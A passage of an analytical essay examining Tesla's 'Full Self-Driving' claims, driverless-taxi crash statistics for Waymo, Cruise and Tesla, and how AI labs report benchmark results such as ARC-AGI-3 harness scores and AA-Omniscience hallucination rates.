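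Nobody could have tested the safety part of this promise in 2016, because the software did not exist. Tesla had no record of driverless miles, and it did not say which human drivers it was comparing the system with or what kind of harm it meant. The hardware claim was much firmer, because Tesla was describing parts it was already installing.

Tesla hedged on timing by saying on its order page that the feature depended on extensive software testing and regulatory approval. That is a reasonable defense against complaints about delay, although Musk weakened it by predicting every year from 2018 that Tesla would succeed by the end of that year, as Electrek's *Tesla changes meaning of ‘Full Self-Driving’, gives up on promise of autonomy* recounts. The hedge doesn't cover customers whose cars turn out to have the wrong computer, some of whom had paid as much as $15,000 for the software.

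### From "Capability" to "Supervised"

For years Tesla sold the package as "Full Self-Driving Capability". From May 2021 its website described a system that would eventually make whole trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In 2024 the company changed the name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By September 2025 it told buyers in small print that the software did not make a car autonomous, and it no longer offered autonomy as a future feature.

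The new label correctly described the driver's role, and Tesla made this part of the change openly, where every customer could see it. But customers who bought the package between 2016 and 2023 had paid for a future driverless car, while later customers were buying a driving assistant with almost the same name.

Tesla has changed the name more outside the United States. In China, it switched to "Intelligent Assisted Driving" in 2025. In Europe, it adopted "Tesla Assisted Driving" in October 2026 after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). The American name is still "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

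### The definition in Musk's pay plan

Also in September 2025, Tesla's board proposed a pay plan that could give Musk shares worth up to $1 trillion. Shareholders approved it on 6 November, with more than 75 percent of votes cast in favour (Meridian, 2025). One of its goals is 10 million active FSD subscriptions, so the plan defines FSD as an advanced driving system, whatever its marketing name, that can perform "transportation tasks that provide autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions".

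Electrek argued that the existing supervised software could easily fit this description. Landymore agreed in *Tesla Admits That Its Cars May Never Fully Drive Themselves* and pointed out that the definition does not mention the industry's levels of automation. On this view, the words "or similar" let Musk meet the goal even if Tesla never sells a driverless car.

The definition can also be read more strictly. A car that needs constant watching is not obviously similar to one that needs none, so the board could decide that only something very close to autonomy counts. The words "under specified driving conditions" are consistent with this reading, because every driverless service is also limited to certain conditions, known as its operational design domain. The clause about marketing names may only be meant to keep a change of name, like the one in Europe, from affecting the count.

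Tesla's method of counting subscriptions supports the looser reading. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), which it submitted to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lists 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions, up from 0.95 million a year earlier. Tesla states in a footnote that it counted them "in accordance with our 2025 CEO Performance Award". All of them were for FSD (Supervised), because customers could not yet subscribe to an unsupervised version, and Tesla acknowledges in another footnote that FSD (Supervised) "does not make the vehicle autonomous". The board could still insist on autonomy when the total approaches 10 million, but it would then have to reject the figures Tesla has been publishing.

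FSD subscriptions are only one part of Musk's pay plan. To receive the maximum, he must also raise Tesla's market value from about $1 trillion to $8.5 trillion and put a million robotaxis on the road, among other goals. Electrek's warning that Tesla could hand Musk hundreds of billions of dollars by cutting the price of FSD to attract subscribers is therefore too simple. The subscription goal is weak because it measures sales, so a subscription counts the same whether the customer is paying for a good driving assistant or a driverless car.

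### The California ruling

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, filed accusations against Tesla over its older wording. An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and concluded that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. The DMV adopted that conclusion on 16 December 2025.

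According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department based its ruling on what Tesla's cars could do at the time. Tesla had advertised features that sounded equivalent to autonomous driving, including trips that required no action from the person in the driver's seat. Its cars could not drive autonomously when the advertisements appeared or when the department ruled. On that reasoning, it did not matter whether Tesla expected to deliver a driverless car one day.

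According to Landymore, Tesla's lawyers have admitted in court that the company had not delivered self-driving, but argued that this was not necessarily fraud. They may be right, because fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, and Musk may have believed all his forecasts. But an advertisement can mislead buyers without any such intention, so Tesla could still lose a case about its advertising even if it defeats a fraud claim.

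The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. By then Tesla had replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with the supervised label. In February 2026, after Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, the department decided not to suspend sales.

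The ruling was about Tesla's wording, and neither the ruling nor the company's change in wording established whether FSD was safe.

### What the driver adds to the crash rate

FSD (Supervised) is a level 2 system, meaning the software steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver remains responsible. Any crash rate for it therefore measures how safely the car and an attentive driver perform together.

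Suppose the software makes an error every 1,000 miles that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in, and drivers catch 99 percent of these errors. Over 100,000 miles, the software makes 100 such errors, and drivers catch all but one. The car therefore crashes once every 100,000 miles with a driver supervising, but it would crash 100 times as often without one.

In general, the distance between crashes equals the distance between errors divided by the share of errors that drivers miss. Cars with very different error rates can therefore have the same crash record.

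| Miles between the software's errors | Share that drivers catch | Miles between crashes with a driver | Miles between crashes without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

Each of these cars crashes once every million miles, but that rate alone doesn't show which of them is nearly ready to drive without supervision.

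Better software can even lead to more crashes if drivers pay less attention. Suppose an update to the car in the top row makes its errors ten times rarer, or one every 10,000 miles. If its drivers relax and catch only 98 percent of them, they will crash every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before. It is hard to assume that drivers will stay attentive when some owners use FSD for 95 percent of their trips, as TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* reports.

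Many errors would end harmlessly even if nobody reacted, so counting every intervention as an avoided crash would make the software look worse than it is. The software also corrects some of the driver's mistakes, for example by braking for a car the driver has not noticed, and an assessment of its safety should count those corrections.

Drivers also decide when to use the software. Many will leave it off in heavy snow, and many will take over when they see trouble ahead. If a person and the software each have a 1 percent chance of crashing in a difficult situation, such as a flooded junction, 1,000 such situations will lead to 10 crashes on average, whoever is driving. If drivers switch the software off well before 900 of them, about nine crashes will count as human driving and one as FSD, even though both are equally likely to crash in any given situation.

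A crash count also leaves out the errors that drivers catch in time. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes a driver who said that a Tesla running FSD failed to stop at an active level crossing and nearly hit a train. One driver's account cannot show how often this happens. Without the driver, it could have been a fatal collision, but crash statistics count it as driving without a crash.

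Detailed records of when drivers took over, and of what the car would otherwise have done, would help separate the software's contribution from the driver's. California requires companies to hand over data on systems above level 2. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, says Tesla does not want to hand over this data, which is why its San Francisco Bay Area taxis still carried safety drivers in October 2026.

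### Tesla's published safety figures

Around the time of its annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Tesla published comparisons between cars using FSD (Supervised) and the average for American roads. *特斯拉股东大会* (新浪汽车, 2026), a Chinese report, gives the rate of major crashes as one ninth of the average, minor crashes as one seventh and non-highway crashes as one sixth.

These figures depend on which crashes Tesla counts. Tesla began publishing quarterly crash figures in 2018, at first for Autopilot, its simpler assistance system. It counted a crash as an Autopilot crash if an airbag or similar restraint went off and the system had been on at any time in the five seconds before impact. The five-second rule is sensible because it keeps Tesla from leaving out crashes in which the software switched off at the last moment. But a crash still counts as human driving if the driver took over ten seconds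 earlier. The figures can also miss crashes that seriously injure a pedestrian, because these may not set off an airbag.

Autopilot's reported safety advantage depends heavily on the comparison group. For the third quarter of 2024, Tesla reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot on and gave a national average of one for every 670,000 miles, a ratio of more than ten to one. But Teslas whose drivers were not using Autopilot went 1.29 million miles between crashes, almost twice the national figure. Compared with those cars, Autopilot's advantage falls to about five and a half to one.

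Teslas crash less often than the average American car even when people drive them, partly because they are newer. The average car on American roads is more than 12 years old, and many cars that old cannot brake automatically in an emergency. Tesla's customers may also differ from other drivers in age and income. Part of Autopilot's further advantage arose because people used it mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile.

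In late 2025 Tesla started to publish separate figures for FSD, dividing crashes into major and minor and separating highways from other roads. This was an improvement because readers no longer had to compare highway miles with city miles. However, readers cannot use the older series to measure how much safer FSD has become, because Tesla changed both the system it was measuring and the way it sorted crashes.

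The December 2026 ratios still use the national average as their baseline. A much fairer comparison would be with the same Tesla models driven by hand, by similar owners on similar roads, with automatic braking on. FSD might well keep an advantage in that comparison, which would matter to a family deciding whether to subscribe, but the result would apply only to people who keep watching the road.

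It would also apply to particular software. Tesla began sending out version 15 in North America on 21 November and says it handles critical safety situations 25 times better than the previous version, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). The crash ratios appeared less than two weeks later, so they must come almost entirely from older versions. They would therefore understate version 15's safety if it is as good as Tesla says, and would not reflect any new faults it has introduced.

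About a million people die on the world's roads each year, and Musk said at the meeting that safer assisted driving could eventually save nearly all of them. Even if fatal crashes worldwide fell to one ninth of today's number, about 110,000 people a year would still die. That reduction would require the figure for major crashes in supervised Teslas to hold for fatal crashes too, in every country and every type of vehicle, and Tesla's figures provide no evidence that it would.

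### What customers had by December 2026

Tesla had 1.7 million paying FSD users by the time of the meeting, and regulators in more than a dozen markets had approved the software. How customers could use it depended on their car's computer.

| Group | What they could use in early December 2026 | Who supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Owners with the current computer, AI4 | FSD (Supervised), with version 15 arriving in North America | The driver, at all times |
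| Owners with the older Hardware 3 | A reduced version 14, first released in the US and South Korea | The driver, at all times |
| Robotaxi passengers in parts of Texas and Florida | Driverless rides in cars that Tesla runs | Nobody in the car |
| Buyers of the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel | Musk promised to sell "a few" that month | Tesla staff currently move stuck cars remotely |

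The details on the Cybercab come from Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). It also reports that Tesla had not finished the software that would let owners free a stuck car themselves.

The taxis show that the 2016 goal was possible. By December they had driven 10 million miles without a driver, and Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, says customers will get the same software. But in 2016 Tesla told buyers that their cars already had the necessary hardware, and it has since accepted that this was wrong for cars built up to 2023.

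At the meeting, Musk described a problem with Hardware 3, the computer Tesla introduced in 2019. He said a controller fault had left it with only an eighth of AI4's effective memory bandwidth, instead of the third it should have had. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a processor can read stored data. A driving program built on a neural network has to reread the network's millions or billions of stored values as new camera images arrive. With an eighth of the bandwidth, a computer can run either a network roughly an eighth of the size or the same network roughly an eighth as often, and running it less often would delay the car's reactions in traffic.

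Tesla's solution was distillation, or training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. The reduced version 14 imitates the AI4 software and can run on Hardware 3. This gives owners a better assistant, but the driver still has to supervise it. *Tesla HW3* (Schock, 2026) concludes that unsupervised driving will never come to these cars and that the hardware upgrade Tesla announced in April 2026 is practically ruled out.

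Tesla owners have waited a long time for a clear answer about free upgrades. In October 2025 the company's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said Tesla wanted to solve autonomy first and look after owners later (Tesla North, *Tesla Confirms FSD 14 ‘Lite’ for Older HW3 Cars Coming in 2026*, 2025). A year later shareholders ranked a question about free upgrades fifth for the company's earnings call, but Tesla skipped it and answered lower-ranked ones (Lambert, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, 2026).

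In December a shareholder asked again, and Musk agreed to offer a discount or let owners transfer their FSD package to a new car, but he gave no terms. Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners*, found that the transfer programme was still listed on Tesla's website as having ended on 31 March. Either offer would also require owners to buy another Tesla, rather than updating the car they already have.

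Tesla has given owners of newer cars a date for unsupervised driving, but in a more limited form than it originally promised. On the October earnings call, Elluswamy said the feature would reach customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. Owners would start by adding their cars to Tesla's taxi fleet, so the cars would drive alone only in the areas where that fleet already operates. Mehrotra (2026), in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*, notes that Tesla had not explained what owners would earn or how insurance would work.

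Starting in a few areas is a sensible way to introduce a driverless car, and Tesla may expand those areas quickly, but an owner in a small town in Montana still couldn't sleep in the back seat on the way to work. In early December 2026, no customer had a car that could drive them without supervision. Tesla doesn't publish the number of customers who do, although it publishes its FSD subscriptions, supervised miles and paid taxi miles every quarter.

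## Driverless services in limited areas and what their crash rates show

People in several American cities could hail a car that drives itself, though Tesla's customers could not yet own one. The largest service belongs to Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. In 2014 the project unveiled a small prototype with no steering wheel or pedals, meant to take people where they wanted to go at the push of a button. By 2018 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, was saying that driverless cars would always have some limits, for example in bad weather.

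Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then added San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. The taxis are level 4 vehicles, in which software does all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions. No level 5 vehicle, which would drive without those limits, exists yet. By February 2026 Waymo had about 3,000 cars in six cities and gave 400,000 paid rides a week. Staff in remote offices respond when the cars send queries.

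### Waymo's crash record

Waymo started with a few streets, which let it collect evidence about them before adding more. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo publishes the mileage and crashes for each area. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
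|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% |
| Anyone injured | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% |

Waymo estimates human crash rates from police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The rates differ greatly by location, with human drivers having 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in the Phoenix comparison and 6.71 in the San Francisco one. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. It makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, so the human rates for those are probably too low.

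The comparison counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A Waymo that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers. Comparing it with one crash per 200 miles would make its rate look twice as high as theirs.

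Waymo chose this method, but peer-reviewed studies have also used it, the largest covering 56.7 million miles. IIHS did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even minor crashes to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report them, so the researchers counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22 percent of 736. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

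Waymo's safety advantage does not appear to come only from having newer cars than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than people driving recent models. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, two of the backers of that analysis, have an interest in the technology, but the result agrees with the crash data.

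This is strong evidence that narrowing the goal was good engineering. Waymo states publicly where its cars operate, limits its main safety claim to those places, and publishes enough data for outsiders to check that claim.

### Where the record stops

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with little or no snow. The company does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. It also says it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately. Its totals combine every version of the software since the service began, though newer versions account for most of the miles.

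The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A lower crash rate than theirs benefits the public, since they are the drivers on the road now. But a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver might want to know which is safer, and Waymo says no public data is good enough to tell.

Driverless crashes also injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found from several companies' federal reports that about half of driverless crashes involve a car with nobody inside. Among the more severe crashes, 28 percent of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars explain about two-fifths of the gap. They cannot explain the fall in crashes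 that set off airbags, because a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

The benefit also varies by the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer front-to-rear ones. A driverless car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind. If freeway crashes are more often front-to-rear, Waymo's advantage there could be smaller.

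Crash rates are a poor way to find dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In December 2025, Waymo agreed to recall its software because its cars had slowed or stopped for school buses and then illegally driven past them, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). This is a serious fault even if no car hits anyone, because a child could have been crossing the road.

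### Cruise

Cruise, owned by General Motors, also limited its driverless taxis to chosen areas, but its public service lasted less than two years. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

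A driverless car should normally pull over after something goes wrong. Here the car did not detect the person underneath it, and pulling over made her injuries worse. A plan for stopping safely, like the one the campus shuttle needed for a sudden storm, therefore has to cover the aftermath of a crash too.

Cruise's federal crash reports do not show how its overall safety compared with Waymo's. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, against 89 for Waymo, but it lacked the mileage needed to calculate Cruise's crash rate.

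Researchers could also leave Cruise out by accident. Jang found that when no one was in the driver's seat, Waymo entered "None" as the type of operator in its reports and Cruise entered "Remote". Anyone who searched the 2021 to 2024 data for "None" would have found 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

### What an average says about one setting

Case mix, the proportion of easy and hard cases behind an average, matters whenever a company moves from one set of roads to another. Suppose a fleet drives M miles and has r crashes per mile, or r × M crashes in all, and a share p of those miles is in one setting, such as city streets. In the worst case, every crash happened in that setting, and the crash rate there is (r × M) ÷ (p × M), or r ÷ p.

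Suppose a company's cars have 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 5.5 in cities. If they drive 90 percent of their miles on highways and 10 percent in cities, their average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1.0 crash per million miles. If the company then opens a taxi service that runs only in cities, it should expect 5.5 crashes per million miles from the same software, because the service has no highway miles to lower the average.

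Someone who knew only the average and the 10 percent share could calculate that the city rate was at most 1.0 ÷ 0.1 = 10 per million miles, but not that it was 5.5.

A breakdown by city is useful because an overall crash rate can hide a much higher rate in one city. Atlanta supplied about 3.2 percent of Waymo's miles, and Waymo's overall rate of injury crashes was 0.67 per million miles. If all those crashes had happened in Atlanta, the rate there would have been 0.67 ÷ 0.032, or about 21, more than three times the human rate of 6.44. Waymo publishes the actual Atlanta rate, which is 0.81.

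The upper limit on a fleet's crash rate in a given condition rises as the share of its miles driven in that condition shrinks. If a fleet has never driven in snow, its record sets no limit on how often it would crash in snow. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are not direct evidence of how often its cars would crash during a Minneapolis winter.

Crash data from other cities can still help estimate the risk in a new one. In his paper on insurance, Jang used data on 648 crashes over 116 million miles in four cities to study how an insurer should set a price when Waymo enters a new city. His model estimates each city's crash rate by combining the city's own record, weighted at only 12 to 46 percent, with the pattern across all four. It predicted crashes much better than a model that treated each city separately. But he adds that each software update can change the risk, and few cities have many miles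 on any one version.

### Zero incidents in 380,000 miles

Tesla removed the safety monitors from some of its robotaxis in January 2026. In July, its head of AI told investors that the cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the incident rate when no incidents have been recorded. If incidents happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. This chance falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. Statisticians therefore use 3 ÷ n as the upper limit, because a higher rate would have produced at least one incident more than 95 percent of the time.

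Tesla's 3 incidents in 380,000 miles amount to one per 127,000 miles, or about 7.9 per million. The true rate may be much lower, but the statement is not enough to establish that.

That limit is too loose for a useful comparison with human drivers. If "notable" meant that someone was hurt, the comparable human rate is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's estimate for Austin, where Tesla's service began. At that rate, human drivers would have a 29 percent chance of driving 380,000 miles without an injury crash, so a fleet no safer than they are could easily have made the same announcement.

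Waymo has also recorded no serious-injury crashes in three of its areas, but over much greater distances.

| Area | Driverless miles | Upper limit per million miles, given zero crashes | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is good evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers there. The Austin result is borderline. In Atlanta, a fleet as dangerous as the average human driver could quite possibly have had the same perfect record.

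The rule also assumes that someone defined "incident" before counting. Compton's report of Tesla's announcement gives no definition of "notable". The word might exclude near misses, traffic offences, and crashes that injured nobody, were caused by another driver, or happened while a remote operator was driving.

A company could reasonably leave out the most trivial collisions. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles and objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. But a company that decides which incidents are notable after seeing them can nearly always report zero notable incidents.

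### Tesla's later mileage and crash reports

Tesla's driverless cars had been in at least six crashes before the July announcement of "zero notable incidents". *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counted three crashes a month in federal reports from May to July, nine in August and six in September. One of the 24 crashes sent someone to hospital.

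Mileage was growing quickly too. Tesla announced on 3 September that it had passed one million unsupervised miles, though James (2026) notes in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that the company gave no breakdown by city. Motorhead puts the total at nearly two million by the end of September.

On those figures, Tesla's cars had about 12 reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's safety page gives a national average for human drivers of 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles. The two rates count different things, so they don't establish the claim in the newsletter's title that Tesla's record is worse than that of humans. If only 22 percent of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for a person to report, as in the IIHS study, its rate would be about 2.6. The share is probably higher now, because the 22 percent figure predates 2025, when the government stopped requiring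 reports of some very minor crashes. Tesla's cars could be somewhat safer than human drivers or considerably more dangerous.

In Motorhead's own numbers, the driverless cars' crash rate per mile seems to have fallen by about half, although Motorhead also argues that crashes rose faster than mileage. Nine of the 24 crashes came by the end of July, when the fleet had driven a little over 380,000 miles, and the other 15 came over roughly 1.5 million more. These counts are too small to be sure that the rate fell.

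Other reports lack the information needed for a rate. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) gives the number of crashes in the Cybercab's first two months of service but not its mileage, so the count cannot show whether it is safer than Tesla's other taxis. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the US road-safety agency is considering a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed in school zones. If the allegation is true, a crash count could miss the problem, as it could miss Waymo's trouble with school buses.

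Ten million driverless miles would be enough for Tesla to show a large reduction in injury crashes, if it has achieved one, because human drivers in Austin would have about 32 over that distance. It would not be enough to show an improvement in serious injuries, which are rarer. Even if Tesla had none, the upper limit on its rate would be 0.3 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.17 in Austin.

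### What the remote staff do

In an ambiguous situation, such as an unusual road closure, a Waymo car can send a question to a remote assistance agent. The agent looks at the scene and answers, or suggests a path around an obstacle. The software keeps control of the car and can reject the advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for the company's 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars.

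Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. In a reply to Senator Edward Markey, who had written to seven companies, Aurora said it designed its driverless trucks so that nobody can drive them remotely (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo wrote that its remote agents do not drive its cars either. A few could prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but they had never done so outside training. Tesla lets its operators take over a car as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 mph.

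Remote driving still carries risk at low speed. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them after the company began running cars without monitors. For two of the five, Tesla mentioned the remote operator only in the written description, not in the field meant for that information. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, also describes a July filing in which Tesla classed a crash as a remote operator collision. Motorhead found no similar case in more than 2,700 reports from the taxi companies Waymo and Zoox.

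An agent's advice can also be dangerous. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted an agent to say whether the bus's signals were on. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. This was two months after the software update that Waymo had said made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

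In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office reasonably treats the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their software will ignore bad advice. The office also asks whether the agent had an American driving licence, because about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, but the NTSB placed this one in Michigan.

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff help their vehicles. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests would mislead, because the software usually resolves the situation before an agent answers. It could avoid that problem by publishing only the number of times an agent's answer changed what the car did.

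The number of staff is a poor substitute for data on how often agents help the cars. Seventy agents on duty at all times work a total of 11,760 hours a week, during which Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles. If each answer took 30 seconds, the agents would have time to help about once every three miles. They may help far less often, but we can't tell from the staffing figures.

Waymo can still fairly say that nobody drives its cars, but not that its service needs no people. Its crash record doesn't show how the cars would perform without human advice, because good advice can prevent crashes, much as a driver's corrections can in a supervised Tesla.

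The companies say their cars would pull over safely if no one answered a request for help, and this is probably true for a single car on a quiet street. Pulling over safely would be harder if a power cut turned off a city's traffic lights. If a tenth of Waymo's 3,000 cars then requested help at once, 70 people would have to answer 300 requests, and cars waiting for an answer might block junctions that ambulances needed.

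The operators who stand by to help the taxis also limit what the taxis' record can show about a privately owned car. That record will be relevant evidence if the same operators are available when Tesla lets customers' cars drive unsupervised. Without them, an owner asleep in the back seat when the car stops at a fallen tree will be relying on a system that Tesla has not yet tested in public.

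## How AI labs report capabilities

Language models have often passed goals sooner than their testers expected, whereas driverless cars arrived years later than their makers predicted. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The foundation thought that even a model able to finish the games might need far more moves than a person. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could barely play them and scored 0.4 percent. By September the company's GPT-6 Astra was using fewer moves than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's models have also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

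Shortfalls turn up in particular claims, which is not enough reason to assume that a lab's announcement usually hides a failure. Finding them requires checking what a score measured, which scores the lab left out, and whether a milestone still means what it did when the lab set it.

### One model, two scores

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and determines what it can remember from one move to the next. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both figures from ARC Prize. Since the model was the same each time, its score depended partly on the harness, much as Waymo's crash record depends partly on its remote staff.

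ARC-AGI-3 scores depend partly on how many moves a player needs compared with people who completed the same level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games, so a score of 100 percent is well above an ordinary first attempt.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, when an earlier model was tested, the harness discarded its private reasoning (the working it does before it answers) after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning and summarises a long history instead of cutting it off.

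ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra show how much this matters. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much working the model does.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model beat its best standard score by 34 points with its memory intact and the effort setting at "none". The 99.9 percent run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

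OpenAI argues that the adapted setup is the realistic one because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, use the same two settings. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps comparisons between companies fair, and it believes a future human-level AI should be able to solve the games under standard conditions. Both arguments are good. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

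Comparing scores from different setups is misleading. Many reports set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent, from the adapted harness, beside the 7.8 percent that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage did this. The fair comparison is between their scores on the standard harness, where Astra's 62.7 percent is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8 percent. The standard score also better shows what changed after September, because it rose to 70.3 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra, while the adapted score had almost no room left to rise.

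A developer who turns on both settings can reasonably claim that GPT-6.2 Astra learns unfamiliar puzzle games at least as efficiently as people do. If the developer's software discards the model's reasoning, the result will probably be closer to the lower score. Neither score shows that the model is reliable at office work, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings. A low score is also weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, since a better harness may bring it out.

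### Knowing more and guessing more

A lab can also keep the test and change which result it emphasises. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed it to penalise wrong guesses, because a test that counts only correct answers scores a wrong guess the same as "I don't know".

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines accuracy as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. It defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, including those the model declined or answered only in part. A model that always guesses and never gives a partial answer therefore has a hallucination rate of 100 percent, whatever its accuracy.

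Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had an accuracy of 58 percent, 10 points higher than Gemini 4 Argon's, but a hallucination rate of 11 percent, compared with Argon's 4 percent. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had compared Argon with GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
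|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | New | 480 | 21 | 499 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | New | 580 | 46 | 374 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Old | 500 | 75 | 425 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Old | 630 | 189 | 181 | 51% |

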